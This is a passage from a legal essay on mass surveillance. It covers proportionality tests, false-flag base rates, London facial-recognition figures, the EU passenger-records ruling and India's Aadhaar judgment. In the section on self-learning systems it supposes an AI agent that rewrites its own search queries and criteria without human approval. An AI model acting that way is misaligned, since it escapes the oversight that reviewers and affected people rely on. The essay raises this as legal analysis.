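Data-protection law also gives a police policy an outside body to enforce it. English courts accept non-statutory rules if the rules operate within a framework of law and can be enforced effectively. Judges can do some of the enforcing themselves. In *Lumba* (2011) the UK Supreme Court held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. But the Home Office had used the secret policy for more than two years before it came to light. An intelligence agency could break its own limits on keeping records for much longer, and without a data regulator, outsiders might never check.

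An Indian agency that relied on a policy would face a further problem. In *Kharak Singh* (1962) the Supreme Court held that police regulations allowing officers to visit a suspect's home at night were only departmental instructions without a basis in statute. They were therefore not "law" that could justify limiting a fundamental right. *Puttaswamy* overruled the part of the case that denied a right to privacy but left this holding in place. A published manual that satisfied an English court might therefore fail in an Indian one. The Indian government would need an Act of Parliament, or rules made under one.

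Even with a statute, the schoolteacher's case differs from Thompson's in ways that should help her. London's police announce their cameras in advance and put up signs, and officers choose the names on the list for reasons the public can read. The High Court relied on the surveillance being open and on the system storing nothing about people beforehand. The agency in Pune searches stored records in secret, and its software picked out the schoolteacher from a pattern, without anyone putting her on a list. A rule that allowed the agency to examine "people whose movements resemble those of known suspects" would be about as vague as the category on which the police lost in *Bridges*, since no reader could tell which journeys count.

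The agency could answer that its software applies the same threshold to everybody, so no official singles anyone out. This would be a fair answer to *Gillan*, which was about an officer's hunch, but a poor answer to the requirement that people have some indication of when the state will examine them. The agency could give that indication without revealing its methods, for example by publishing which databases it searches, which offences it searches for and what an officer must confirm before acting on a flag.

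Even if it published all of that, the legality test would do very little for her, because a clear rule can still be harsh. A statute that ordered police to scan every face on every street and keep the scans for 75 years would leave officers no discretion to use arbitrarily. The High Court took its test for arbitrariness from *Gallagher* (2019), a UK Supreme Court case on the disclosure of criminal records. One claimant, P, had stolen a 99p book in 1999, when she was homeless and mentally ill, and had then failed to appear in court. Because she had two convictions, the rules required her to disclose both, however old they were, whenever she applied for work with children. The rules were clear, and most of the judges held that they met the legality test but were disproportionate.

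## Testing whether the system works

A surveillance law that passes the legality test usually meets the next requirement, a legitimate aim, because catching terrorists or thieves plainly is one. The judge then considers suitability, or whether the measure serves that aim. Governments rarely lose at this stage, even when the software makes a lot of mistakes, because a measure only has to help a little and the government holds most of the evidence on how well it works.

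The Court of Justice has set a low standard for suitability. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Austrian claimants pointed out that criminals could avoid data retention by communicating anonymously. The court agreed that this made retention less effective but still found it suitable. In *Schwarz* (2013), a German passport applicant who had refused to give his fingerprints argued that fingerprint checks make errors. The court replied that the checks did not have to be wholly reliable, as long as they made it significantly less likely that a border guard would accept the wrong person.

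Governments sometimes lose in court. In *Bank Mellat*, a majority of the UK Supreme Court found it irrational to shut one Iranian bank out of London's markets over a risk common to international banks. In *Frank Vitus*, the government lost after Google explained that the map pin Indian police wanted could not track anybody.

Claimants seldom get such simple proof. British police use face-matching software to search the custody photographs in the Police National Database. In December 2025 the government published tests of that software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. At a low matching threshold, searches for white people who were not in the database returned a wrong candidate 0.04% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. The Guardian reported that police leaders had raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias, then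 reversed the change after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard about the bias only the week before the tests were published. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. A claimant would have had little hope of finding out about the bias when even the regulator did not know.

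### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose an agency searches the records of 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets. Its software finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

Suppose an agency uses software to screen a million people, 100 of whom are targets. The software correctly flags 90 of the targets, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 people, or about 1,000. Only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 people flagged are targets.

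Innocent people outnumber targets by almost ten thousand to one, so a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. Some improvements help much more than others.

| Change to the example | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The software finds every target | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
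| The agency searches 10,000 people, including 50 targets | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| The agency searches 1.4 billion people, including 10,000 targets | 9,000 | 1.4 million | 0.6% |

Finding more targets barely changes the share, but searching a smaller group that is more likely to contain targets changes it a lot. This is a practical argument for the German rule that police need facts about a particular danger before they run an intrusive analysis. The last row shows roughly what would happen if the agency in Pune ran the same software on all of India.

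Even so, the software in the first row would probably pass the suitability test. A person picked at random from the million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a target, while a person on the list has about a 1 in 12 chance. The software has also reduced the number of files that officers need to read from a million to about a thousand. The claimant's point that eleven flags in twelve are wrong is about harm, which depends on what happens after a flag. A judge might accept that error rate if an analyst reads each file for ten minutes and deletes the wrong ones, but it looks terrible if a flag alone stops the schoolteacher from boarding a plane.

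Her best argument on suitability would be about the officers' time. If they can properly investigate only 100 of the 1,090 people and choose them at random, they will find about eight targets and investigate about 92 innocent people. Those hours might have produced more if spent on suspects the officers already knew about, and the government would have to show otherwise.

The agency may also not know whether the 90% figure is true. It can count the people it flagged but not the targets it missed, because it doesn't know who those targets are.

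### What London's figures measure

London's figures are much better than those in the invented example. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every use of live facial recognition from 6 January to 16 October. The entries total about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts.

The Metropolitan Police prefers to calculate its false-alert rate as a share of faces scanned. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports a rate of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, from ten false alerts among more than three million faces. This is the chance that an innocent passer-by triggers an alert. For someone an officer has just stopped, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that are wrong. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, reports 2,077 alerts that year, so about 0.5%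 were wrong.

Both London figures are low, but a system can do well on one and very badly on the other. From early 2026 the British Transport Police tried the technology at busy London railway stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was wrong.

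| | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to 16 October 2026 | About 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

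A police lawyer could truthfully tell a judge that the railway cameras were as accurate as the Met's, even though they had found nobody. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000 without leading directly to any arrests. One alert is far too few to give a reliable percentage, but a judge considering suitability should care much more about the lack of arrests than about the low false-alert rate.

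The Met's alerts have become far more reliable. South West Londoner reports that 87.5% were false in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. The current figure may be slightly too low. About 50 of the 2026 alerts are recorded as true but unconfirmed, apparently because officers thought the match was right but never confirmed the person's identity. If all of those were wrong, the share of wrong alerts would be about 2.3%. A correct alert may also achieve little. Fewer than half of the alerts in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest, partly because the watchlists include people under court orders, whom officers may check and then let go.

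Errors by ethnic group are harder to judge. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in that year were Black. The Met called the imbalance statistically insignificant because the sample was so small. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was 45% or more, eight out of ten could fairly easily be chance. If it was 13.5%, as in London's population at the 2021 census, the odds against a chance result that high would be more than 100,000 to one. The cameras often stand in areas where the share is well above the city's average, so the true figure is somewhere in between, and a court could ask the force for its estimate.

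Both biased software and the makeup of a watchlist can lead to more false matches for Black people. Face-matching programs tend to confuse people of the same sex and ethnicity, so if a watchlist contains a high proportion of Black men, the software is more likely to mistake a Black man passing by for someone on it.

We can infer little from the London results about the software that flagged the schoolteacher. A face is nearly unique, but many innocent people take the same trains and cross the same borders as suspects, so software that looks for patterns of movement should make many more mistakes. The London police also find out about errors within minutes, when an officer stops someone and checks a name. Nobody has stopped the schoolteacher, and if nobody ever does, the agency could wrongly count flagging her as a success.

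### Passenger records and the human check

The closest European case to hers is *Ligue des droits humains*, which the Court of Justice decided on 21 June 2022. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send governments the booking records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU, including itineraries and contact, payment and baggage details. A special unit in each country compares the records with databases of wanted people and with pre-determined criteria, which might be a combination of route, luggage and payment method typical of drug couriers. The Ligue, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive in 2017, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice.

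Staff in these units check each automated match by hand. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) highlights their finding that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. About one flag in six was therefore right, twice the share in the invented example. But "right" here means only that an official thought the passenger worth a closer look, so the share who had done anything wrong was presumably lower.

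The court held that the errors limited the system's usefulness but did not make it unsuitable, since the matching had identified some passengers who posed a risk. It added that suitability depended essentially on the manual check working properly. This is stricter than the position in *Schwarz*, because a government that relied on the software alone could now fail the suitability test.

*Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out what the check requires. Governments must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminated. The pre-determined criteria must take account of evidence pointing to innocence as well as guilt. A passenger must be able to understand how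 the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine them, and so must she, unless state security is at stake.

At least the reviewers in 2018 and 2019 were not simply approving the computer's results, since they rejected most of them. Whether they also rejected some real suspects is unknown.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) upheld the directive by reading it very narrowly, because it interprets EU laws in a way that keeps them valid where their wording allows. Governments may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime with some link to air travel, and not for immigration control. They may keep everyone's records for six months, but after that only those of passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk. They may cover all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist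 threat.

### The ban on self-learning systems

The court also prohibited the units from using AI in "self-learning systems" that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It relied on the word "pre-determined" in the directive and on the opacity of such systems. If nobody can tell why a program produced a match, a reviewer cannot check it properly and a passenger cannot challenge it.

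The ban's literal wording does not cover most current models. Engineers normally train a model on past cases, test it and then freeze its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The released version does not change itself in use, and somebody approves each new version. A government could call this approval human review. This review would be limited, since nobody can read millions of weights, but an official could look at the new version's test results before approving it.

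*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, describes the passage as aimed at self-learning algorithms used in developing the criteria. On that reading, the ban would also cover a model that learned its criteria from data, even if its weights were later fixed. The court's worry about opacity supports this, because fixing the weights does not make them easier to understand.

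AI agents built on language models are an easier case. An agent told to look for possible terrorists might write its own database queries, see which ones produce results, and save notes on what to try next time. Its weights would stay the same, but it would change the search criteria without anyone's approval, which is almost exactly what the court described. A unit could probably avoid the problem by having a person approve each new query.

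For models with fixed weights, the duty to let passengers understand the criteria will probably cause governments more trouble than the ban. Governments can easily explain a rule such as "one-way ticket, paid in cash, no luggage", but not a score that a model calculates from hundreds of details. A vague summary would hardly help a passenger decide whether to sue. Neither the duty nor the ban binds the agency in Pune, though an Indian judge could adopt the reasoning behind them.

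### Two inquiries into mass collection

Courts rarely measure for themselves whether mass surveillance works. Two official inquiries with access to secret files tried to, and they reached different conclusions about similar data.

The British one began in 2016, while Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Bill. Under pressure from campaigners and the opposition, the government asked David Anderson, a barrister who was then its independent reviewer of terrorism laws, to examine the practical case for four powers. The powers were bulk interception, the bulk acquisition of phone and internet records, the use of bulk personal datasets such as travel records, and bulk equipment interference, or large-scale hacking of devices. The civil liberties group Liberty (2016) notes that he had two months.

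Anderson chose a small team with security clearance. They studied about 60 cases supplied by the agencies, questioned officials, read internal assessments of how useful the powers were, and considered whether other methods would have produced the same result. In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), Anderson found the operational case proven for the first three powers. For bulk equipment interference, which the agencies had not yet used, Big Brother Watch's *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) quotes him as finding a "distinct (though not yet proven) operational case". His remit did not include whether the powers were proportionate.

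His method was good for finding out whether bulk collection can help, but less good for finding out how often it doesn't, because the agencies had a strong incentive to supply examples of success.

The American inquiry was stricter. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported on the collection of Americans' phone records, the programme that the leaked Verizon order had exposed. Officials had credited surveillance with contributing to 54 terrorism cases, but the phone records had played a part in only 12. The board reviewed the files on those 12 to see what the records had added. Mostly they had repeated what the FBI already knew, or reassured investigators that a foreign plot had no American link. The board could not identify one threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of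 an investigation.

In one case the records had arguably led to a previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. The board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. It recommended ending the programme by three votes to two. The dissenters objected to judging the programme by past successes alone, as it might prove valuable in a future emergency. That is a reasonable argument for any kind of insurance, but a court that accepted it without limit could never find a surveillance programme unsuitable.

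The two reports differ partly because Anderson and the American board asked different questions. Anderson looked for useful contributions and found that phone records had made many. The American board looked for investigations that would have ended differently without those records. Suitability requires only a useful contribution, while the board's question is closer to what a judge has to decide at the necessity stage.

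The board's standard could be met. In July 2014 the board reported on section 702, the power at issue in *Clapper*, and found about 30 cases in which surveillance under that section had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot.

Later evidence supported the board's view of the phone records. In 2020 a federal appeals court read the classified file in Moalin's case and said that officials' public statements had given a misleading impression of the programme's role in it, though the court upheld his conviction. Congress had replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, under which the phone companies kept the records, and the National Security Agency shut that version down in 2019. The board reported in 2020 that the narrower programme had cost $100 million over four years and had given the FBI new information only twice, leading to one investigation. Nobody appears to have published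 a comparable review of the usefulness of Britain's bulk powers since Anderson's.

### What a court could ask for

Judges can insist on evidence of accuracy, as they did in *Bridges*. The Court of Appeal also held that South Wales Police had breached its duty as a public body to consider equality, because the force had never tried to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data, calling them commercially confidential. The court said the refusal was understandable but did not excuse the force. In India, a claimant might build a similar argument on the right to equality in Article 14.

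A test should use people like those the system will search. Software trained on suspects from Kashmir might work well there but wrongly flag many lorry drivers in Maharashtra. The agency should also test the software on cases it was not trained on, and test it again after every significant update, because the old results apply to a different model. Laboratory tests may miss problems that appear in the field. In India, for example, Aadhaar's fingerprint checks failed to recognise some of the people entitled to rations.

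Measuring error rates by group takes large samples. As a rule of thumb, if a test of *n* people produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*. If a test of 300 Muslim women produced no false flags, the true rate for that group could therefore still be about 1%, ten times the rate in the invented example. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take a test of about 3,000 Muslim women with no false flags. The court should ask about missed targets as well as false flags. Essex Police tested its facial recognition software and found that it detected 94% of the Black men it should have recognised and 86% of the white men, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. That gap makes a wanted Black man more likely to be caught than a wanted white man, though it does not directly harm innocent people.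 The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force paused its cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

A trial before wide use would answer most of these questions, provided the agency says beforehand what result would make it stop. The railway trial found almost nothing, yet Liang reports that the technology is still spreading in London. The Met's own trial of fixed cameras in Croydon produced one false alert from 470,000 faces, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the force will keep the cameras. The force also pointed to a fall in crime there, but that is good evidence only if crime fell less in similar places without cameras.

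A trial on real people's records is itself an interference, so it needs a legal basis. The agency in Pune could reduce the intrusion by starting with old data. It could train the software on records up to 2024, run it on those from 2025, and count how many of the people flagged had come under suspicion for other reasons by 2027. It could then give a judge the totals without names. The judge would need to allow for the possibility that some of the people wrongly flagged were under suspicion only because of an earlier version of the same software.

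## Testing necessity and balance in the Aadhaar judgment

Suitability is easy to show, so a case that gets that far usually depends on necessity and balance. India's Supreme Court considered both in its Aadhaar judgment of 26 September 2018, when the country had no general data-protection law. A judge hearing the schoolteacher's case would probably start with that judgment.

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that a government body, the Unique Identification Authority of India, issues to residents after storing their photograph, fingerprints and iris scans in a central database. A woman collecting subsidised grain gives her number and puts a finger on the shopkeeper's reader, which checks with the database whether the two match. The government launched Aadhaar in 2009 without a statute, and about a billion people had enrolled before the Aadhaar Act came into force in 2016. By 2018 the government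 required Aadhaar for 252 schemes, from food rations and tuberculosis care to children's painting competitions.

K.S. Puttaswamy filed the first petition in 2012. Four of the five judges upheld most of the scheme. India Legal's *Aadhaar verdict* records that Justice A.K. Sikri wrote the main opinion for three of them, Justice Ashok Bhushan wrote his own, and Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissented.

### The majority on alternatives to fingerprints

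Sikri's opinion in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and Another versus Union of India and Others* deals with legality quickly, because an Act was in place by then. It then applies a test of legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance, which Scroll.in traces to his 2016 decision in *Modern Dental College*. Safeguards are not a separate part of the test. Necessity requires that there be no "less restrictive but equally effective alternative".

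The words "equally effective" favour the government more than the *Bank Mellat* test does, because that test allows for a somewhat less effective alternative. Earlier in the opinion, Sikri had described with approval a more flexible method from the constitutional scholar David Bilchitz. Under this method, a judge lists the possible alternatives, asks whether each would achieve the aim in a real and substantial way, compares their effects on the right, and decides whether one is preferable.

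Sikri did not go through those steps. He gave necessity a single paragraph. He held that past fraud in welfare schemes showed that no milder measure would work, and added that the petitioners could not suggest one even when the judges asked repeatedly.

Two paragraphs later he recorded their argument that "there are various other methods available for identification". He had also accepted that people can identify themselves in many other ways, but said that the poorest and those who cannot read often lack the papers to do so. That is a good reason to offer Aadhaar to people without papers, but it does not explain why a woman who already has a ration card and a voter card must also give her fingerprints.

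The government told the court that people whose fingerprints failed to match could prove their identity with other documents. If a voter card is good enough for them, it might be good enough for everyone. The government could reply that officials can carefully check a few exceptions but not a billion, and that the old frauds would return. That may well be right, but the majority did not ask the government for evidence.

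A proper inquiry would have separated two jobs that Aadhaar does. When someone enrols, the Authority compares her fingerprints with everyone else's, so that nobody can register twice under different names. This probably needs a central database. The monthly check at the ration shop only has to establish that the woman at the counter is the cardholder. A card with her fingerprint stored on a chip could do that without contacting the database or leaving a central record of each visit. The government might have shown that such cards were too expensive or too easy to forge, but the judgment does not test this alternative.

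### Weighing privacy against food

Sikri called balance the most important part of the test. He rejected the government's argument that nobody could reasonably expect privacy in the data it collected, but held that the intrusion was minimal. He reasoned that the Authority takes a few basic details at enrolment, records nothing about religion, caste, income or health, and does not learn why someone is proving their identity. He added that people already give fingerprints for passports and to unlock their phones.

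He weighed privacy against the rights to food, work and shelter, which Indian courts derive from the right to life. In his view, the same poor person held the rights on both sides, so the court was not sacrificing her privacy for anyone else's benefit. He concluded that enrolment empowered her.

He relied on reports that the Attorney General had listed to show the size of the problem. Auditors had found 19.3 million bogus ration cards in 13 states in 2000. In 2005 the Planning Commission estimated that about a sixth of subsidised grain disappeared through "ghost" cards issued to people who did not exist. According to the government's *Economic Survey* for 2014–15, households received only 59% of subsidised kerosene. These reports give strong evidence of waste, but they do not measure how much of it Aadhaar stopped. Fingerprints can remove ghost cards, but they do not stop a dealer from giving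 a real customer four kilos of rice and recording five.

### What the majority cut

The majority removed a good deal of the scheme around the welfare core.

| Provision | What it allowed | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar Act, section 7 | Requiring Aadhaar for state subsidies, benefits and services | Upheld for welfare aimed at deprived groups, but not for earned pensions or school examinations |
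| Income Tax Act, section 139AA | Requiring Aadhaar for tax returns and tax numbers | Upheld |
| Aadhaar Act, section 57 | Use by companies and private individuals to check identity | Struck down |
| Aadhaar Act, section 33(1) | Disclosure by court order | Kept, but the person must have a hearing |
| Aadhaar Act, section 33(2) | Disclosure for national security on a senior official's direction | Struck down as it stood |
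| Money-laundering rules | Requiring Aadhaar for every bank account | Struck down |
| Telecoms ministry circular, March 2017 | Linking every mobile number to Aadhaar | Struck down |
| Authentication Regulations | Archiving records of identity checks for five years | Limited to six months |

The majority applied the necessity test strictly to the rule on bank accounts. The government said that linking every account to Aadhaar would fight money laundering. The judges replied that it had not explained how, that banks already had other ways to check their customers, and that the rule treated the whole population as suspects. The government lost on this point because it had not justified the measure, but on welfare the majority ruled against the petitioners for not proposing a better one.

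The judges were more lenient with the tax rule, which served much the same purpose. They had more evidence for it, since the tax authorities had found people using several tax numbers to hide income. Still, a claimant challenging mass surveillance should cite the bank ruling first. If a government needs a good explanation to treat every account holder as a possible money launderer, it should need at least as good an explanation to screen everyone's travel records with software that looks for terrorists.

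Section 33(2), the provision closest to an intelligence agency's work, let an official of joint secretary rank or above direct the Authority to disclose a person's identity details and the record of their identity checks. Although the majority had been generous to the government on welfare, it did not leave security access to officials alone. It accepted that national security could justify disclosure, but said that a more senior official should decide and that a judge, preferably from a High Court, should take part.

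### Chandrachud's dissent and the burden of proof

In his dissent, Chandrachud reasoned that a state must justify any restriction of a right. The state therefore had to show that it could not deliver food and other benefits without violating privacy and dignity, and in his view it had not.

He also considered each benefit separately. He held that making a retired official's pension depend on a fingerprint was disproportionate, because she has earned it through years of service and fingerprints wear away with age. For school meals, the state wants to be sure that the child eating lunch is a real pupil, which it can check in less intrusive ways. Bar and Bench's *Proportionality Test for Aadhaar* compares the two opinions and quotes his conclusion on schools, that the state had "failed to demonstrate" that a less intrusive method than biometrics would not work.

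He denied that privacy and food were in conflict. The government had required people to give fingerprints to receive rations, and then asked the court to choose between privacy and food. If the government could deliver rations without taking fingerprints, the court would not need to weigh one against the other.

He was also less sure than Sikri that the data were harmless. The Act forbids the Authority to record caste, but a person whom officials rescue from manual scavenging (cleaning latrines by hand, work that falls to the lowest castes) must give her Aadhaar number to get help starting another job. The scheme's database then marks that number as a former scavenger's, and anyone who can combine that database with the Authority's can see this. This matters a good deal for AI because software that links records has to work out whether the R. Joshi on a train booking is the same R. Joshi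 who owns a phone, and a shared number would settle the question.

At the necessity stage, the schoolteacher's case would probably depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the judges followed the majority's approach to welfare, they could ask her to propose a less intrusive way to find terrorists, which she could hardly do without knowing how the agency's system works. Under Chandrachud's approach, the agency would have to explain why it could not, for example, start with the contacts of known suspects instead of everyone's records.

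Under his version, the state would always lose if it had to prove that no alternative existed, because no government can rule out every conceivable one. A fairer rule would require the claimant to name a plausible alternative and the government to show why it would not work. The Aadhaar petitioners had at least pointed to other forms of identification, which should have been enough to require an answer.

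Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Act, partly on necessity grounds and partly because he held that the government had wrongly passed it as a money bill, a procedure that sidesteps the upper house of Parliament.

### The disputed figures

The judges had very different numbers in front of them.

| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 99.76% accuracy | The Authority | Biometric checks nationally |
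| 2.76 million people excluded | The petitioners | Their calculation from a 0.232% failure rate |
| 49% failure in Jharkhand, 37% in Rajasthan, 6% in Gujarat | *Economic Survey*, 2016–17 | Estimates of authentication failure by state |
| 10% of 80 households excluded | A survey in Hyderabad | Ration shops |
| 16 of 100 pensioners unpaid | A study near Ranchi in Jharkhand | Pensions stopped over Aadhaar problems |
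| 3.99 billion rupees saved | The government | Pension spending, to the end of 2016 |

The Authority's figure and the one for Jharkhand can both be true, because a ration shop needs more than a good fingerprint match. The customer's number must be correctly entered on her ration card, the machine must work, and the shop must be connected to the Authority's servers. Light rain was sometimes enough to break that connection in rural Jharkhand, according to a study by the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues that Chandrachud cited. The Authority's own chief executive told the court in March 2018 that checks for government services succeeded about 88% of the time.

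The harm done by a 12% failure rate depends on why the checks fail. If the connection is poor and each attempt is independent, a customer who tries twice fails both times only 1.4% of the time, and one who tries three times fails every time about 0.2% of the time. But if a labourer's fingertips are worn, she will fail on every attempt, every month. The average failure rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a court would learn far more from the number of entitled households that went without grain.

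Some of the evidence against Aadhaar is also weaker than it looks. The Andhra Pradesh government commissioned a study after 22% of ration customers failed to collect their grain in May 2015. Chandrachud read it as finding that half the beneficiaries in the areas surveyed could not get their rations because of technical problems. But the report's title refers to "left over beneficiaries", which suggests the researchers looked only at people who had missed their grain. In that case the share of all customers affected would be about half of 22%, or one in nine, which is still a lot of people for a food scheme to turn away.

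The government's savings figure has a similar problem. The economist Reetika Khera, whom Chandrachud quoted at length, pointed out that spending falls whether officials remove a pensioner who does not exist or wrongly remove a real one. In Rajasthan, officials had recorded living pensioners as dead and presented the money as savings. The 3.99 billion rupees therefore includes an unknown amount wrongly withheld from real pensioners.

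Sikri did not resolve these disputes. Right after the petitioners' argument on exclusion, the published opinion still has a stray note, "TO DICTATE FURTHER", that lists "Studies on exclusion", which suggests that he meant to say more about them. He accepted the government's assurance that nobody would lose benefits over a failed match, and reasoned that scrapping Aadhaar because of a 0.232% failure rate would hurt everyone for whom it worked. Chandrachud answered that no failure rate is acceptable when the benefit is food. That seems too strict, because the old paper system excluded people too, and a judge has to compare the errors of both.

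### Jamaica and Kenya

On 12 April 2019, less than seven months after the Aadhaar judgment, three judges of Jamaica's Supreme Court unanimously struck down a similar law. The National Identification and Registration Act 2017 would have required every resident to give biometric data to a central database and made refusing to enrol an offence. Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, brought the case. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes compared the two Aadhaar opinions and preferred Chandrachud's, which he found more sensitive to privacy and freedom. He put the burden of proof on the government and found its evidence inadequate.

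The dissent was only one reason for the different result. Jamaica's constitution permits only limits that are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society", which plainly requires the government to justify them. Article 21 of India's Constitution has no such words. Jamaica's law was also harsher because it made refusing to enrol an offence, which the Aadhaar scheme, voluntary on paper, did not.

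Kenya's High Court partly upheld a scheme to register the whole population for a single number, the Huduma Namba, in *Nubian Rights Forum v Attorney General* on 30 January 2020. The government had already begun registration. Kenya's constitution expressly requires the state to prove that a limit on a right is justified, and lists less restrictive means among the factors to consider. The judges struck down the power to collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes as intrusive and unnecessary. They allowed the rest on condition that the government first enacted a comprehensive regulatory framework.

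India's judges had faced the same gap in the law. They urged the government to pass a robust data-protection statute soon but let the scheme continue without one. Parliament passed the statute five years later. If the Indian court had imposed the Kenyan condition, the government would have had a strong reason to act sooner.

The Kenyan government then started issuing identity cards, and on 14 October 2021 another High Court judge, Jairus Ngaah, quashed the decision to issue them. Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk, and officials had not done one. Like the Austrian decision on face matching, this ruling depended on ordinary data-protection law, and the Kenyan Act has its own exemption for processing necessary for national security.

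### Do Indian courts defer too much?

Aparna Chandra, an Indian constitutional scholar, thinks the Aadhaar judgment is typical of how the Supreme Court uses proportionality. In *Proportionality in India: A Bridge to Nowhere?* (2020), she argues that the Court has adopted the language of proportionality without its main benefit, which is making the state justify what it does. In her account, the judges recite the stages of the test but accept the government's account of the facts and the alternatives.

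In January 2020, the Supreme Court held in *Anuradha Bhasin* that the government's internet shutdown in Kashmir had to be necessary and proportionate, and explained the test at length. It then told officials to review their own orders, without deciding whether the shutdown passed.

There is a reasonable case for deference, since judges cannot run a ration system and a mistaken order could leave millions of people without grain. By 2018 nearly 1.1 billion people had enrolled, so a ruling against the scheme would have been very disruptive. But this was partly because the government had kept expanding Aadhaar while the case was pending. *Aadhaar After Privacy* (Padmanabhan and Khosla, 2017) called this expansion an attempt to present the court with a *fait accompli*. The paper argued for a stricter standard than ordinary proportionality because people had no real choice about giving their biometrics.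 It also noted that the Authority had little incentive to report its own failures, because it both kept the data and dealt with leaks. Judges who defer to the Authority's account of its own system are therefore relying on a party with an interest in defending it.

Since Chandra wrote, the court has applied the necessity stage more strictly in some cases. In February 2024 it struck down electoral bonds, which let donors give money to political parties anonymously. The government argued that the secrecy protected donors' privacy. The judges held that it had not shown this to be the least restrictive way to reconcile privacy with voters' right to information, and pointed to milder options. The year before, the government lost *Madhyamam Broadcasting* despite pleading national security. Chandrachud, by then Chief Justice, wrote the leading opinion in both cases. He retired in November 2024, and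 it is unclear whether his successors will be as demanding.

### Can a court weigh privacy against welfare at all?

The Greek legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis raised a more basic objection in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009). He argued that weighing needs a common unit, as when a shopkeeper compares two bags of rice in kilos, and that privacy and public safety have none. Judges who claim to balance them are making a moral judgment and presenting it as a measurement. Worse, balancing lets a large enough public benefit override any right, which is what rights are meant to prevent.

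The Aadhaar majority's reasoning is open to this charge. Justice Sikri called the intrusion minimal and the welfare benefits vital, which made the result obvious. Justice Chandrachud, in dissent, described the collection of the same fingerprints as a threat to people's dignity, and found the opposite result just as obvious.

Kai Möller replied to Tsakyrakis in *Proportionality: Challenging the Critics* (2012). He accepted that judges have no scale for weighing interests, but argued that balancing can mean moral reasoning about which interest matters more in a given case. People do this all the time. Someone can turn down a better-paid job to stay near her elderly parents without putting a rupee value on them, and she can still explain her choice and others can criticise it.

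Some benefits and harms are easy to compare without a common unit. A child clearly should not have to give her fingerprints to enter a painting competition. It is much harder to compare a small reduction in food fraud with a small risk that officials will misuse a billion people's records, and the result may depend mostly on the judge. National security makes the problem worse because a government can always argue that its measure might prevent a massacre.

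Courts can reduce the problem by examining necessity more closely, which means comparing measures that serve the same aim. How much fraud a chip card would stop compared with a central database is largely a question of fact. A court that answers it properly may never need to weigh privacy against food. If it does, it will weigh privacy only against the extra fraud that the database prevents. In the Aadhaar case, the majority weighed privacy against the entire value of the welfare system, although most of that value would have existed without fingerprints.

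### The APAAR school identity case

The Supreme Court had a chance to apply the test again on 20 July 2026, in *Abhishek Baxi & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors*. APAAR, the Automated Permanent Academic Account Registry, gives each pupil a lifelong number, linked to Aadhaar, that the state uses to collect her academic records from school onwards. No statute authorises it. The education ministry said in 2023 that parental consent was required, but its form gave parents no way to refuse. In August 2025 the Central Board of Secondary Education, which runs national school examinations, made an APAAR number a condition of registering for its exams from 2026. The Aadhaar majority said in 2018 that the board could not require Aadhaar, because examinations are not welfare.

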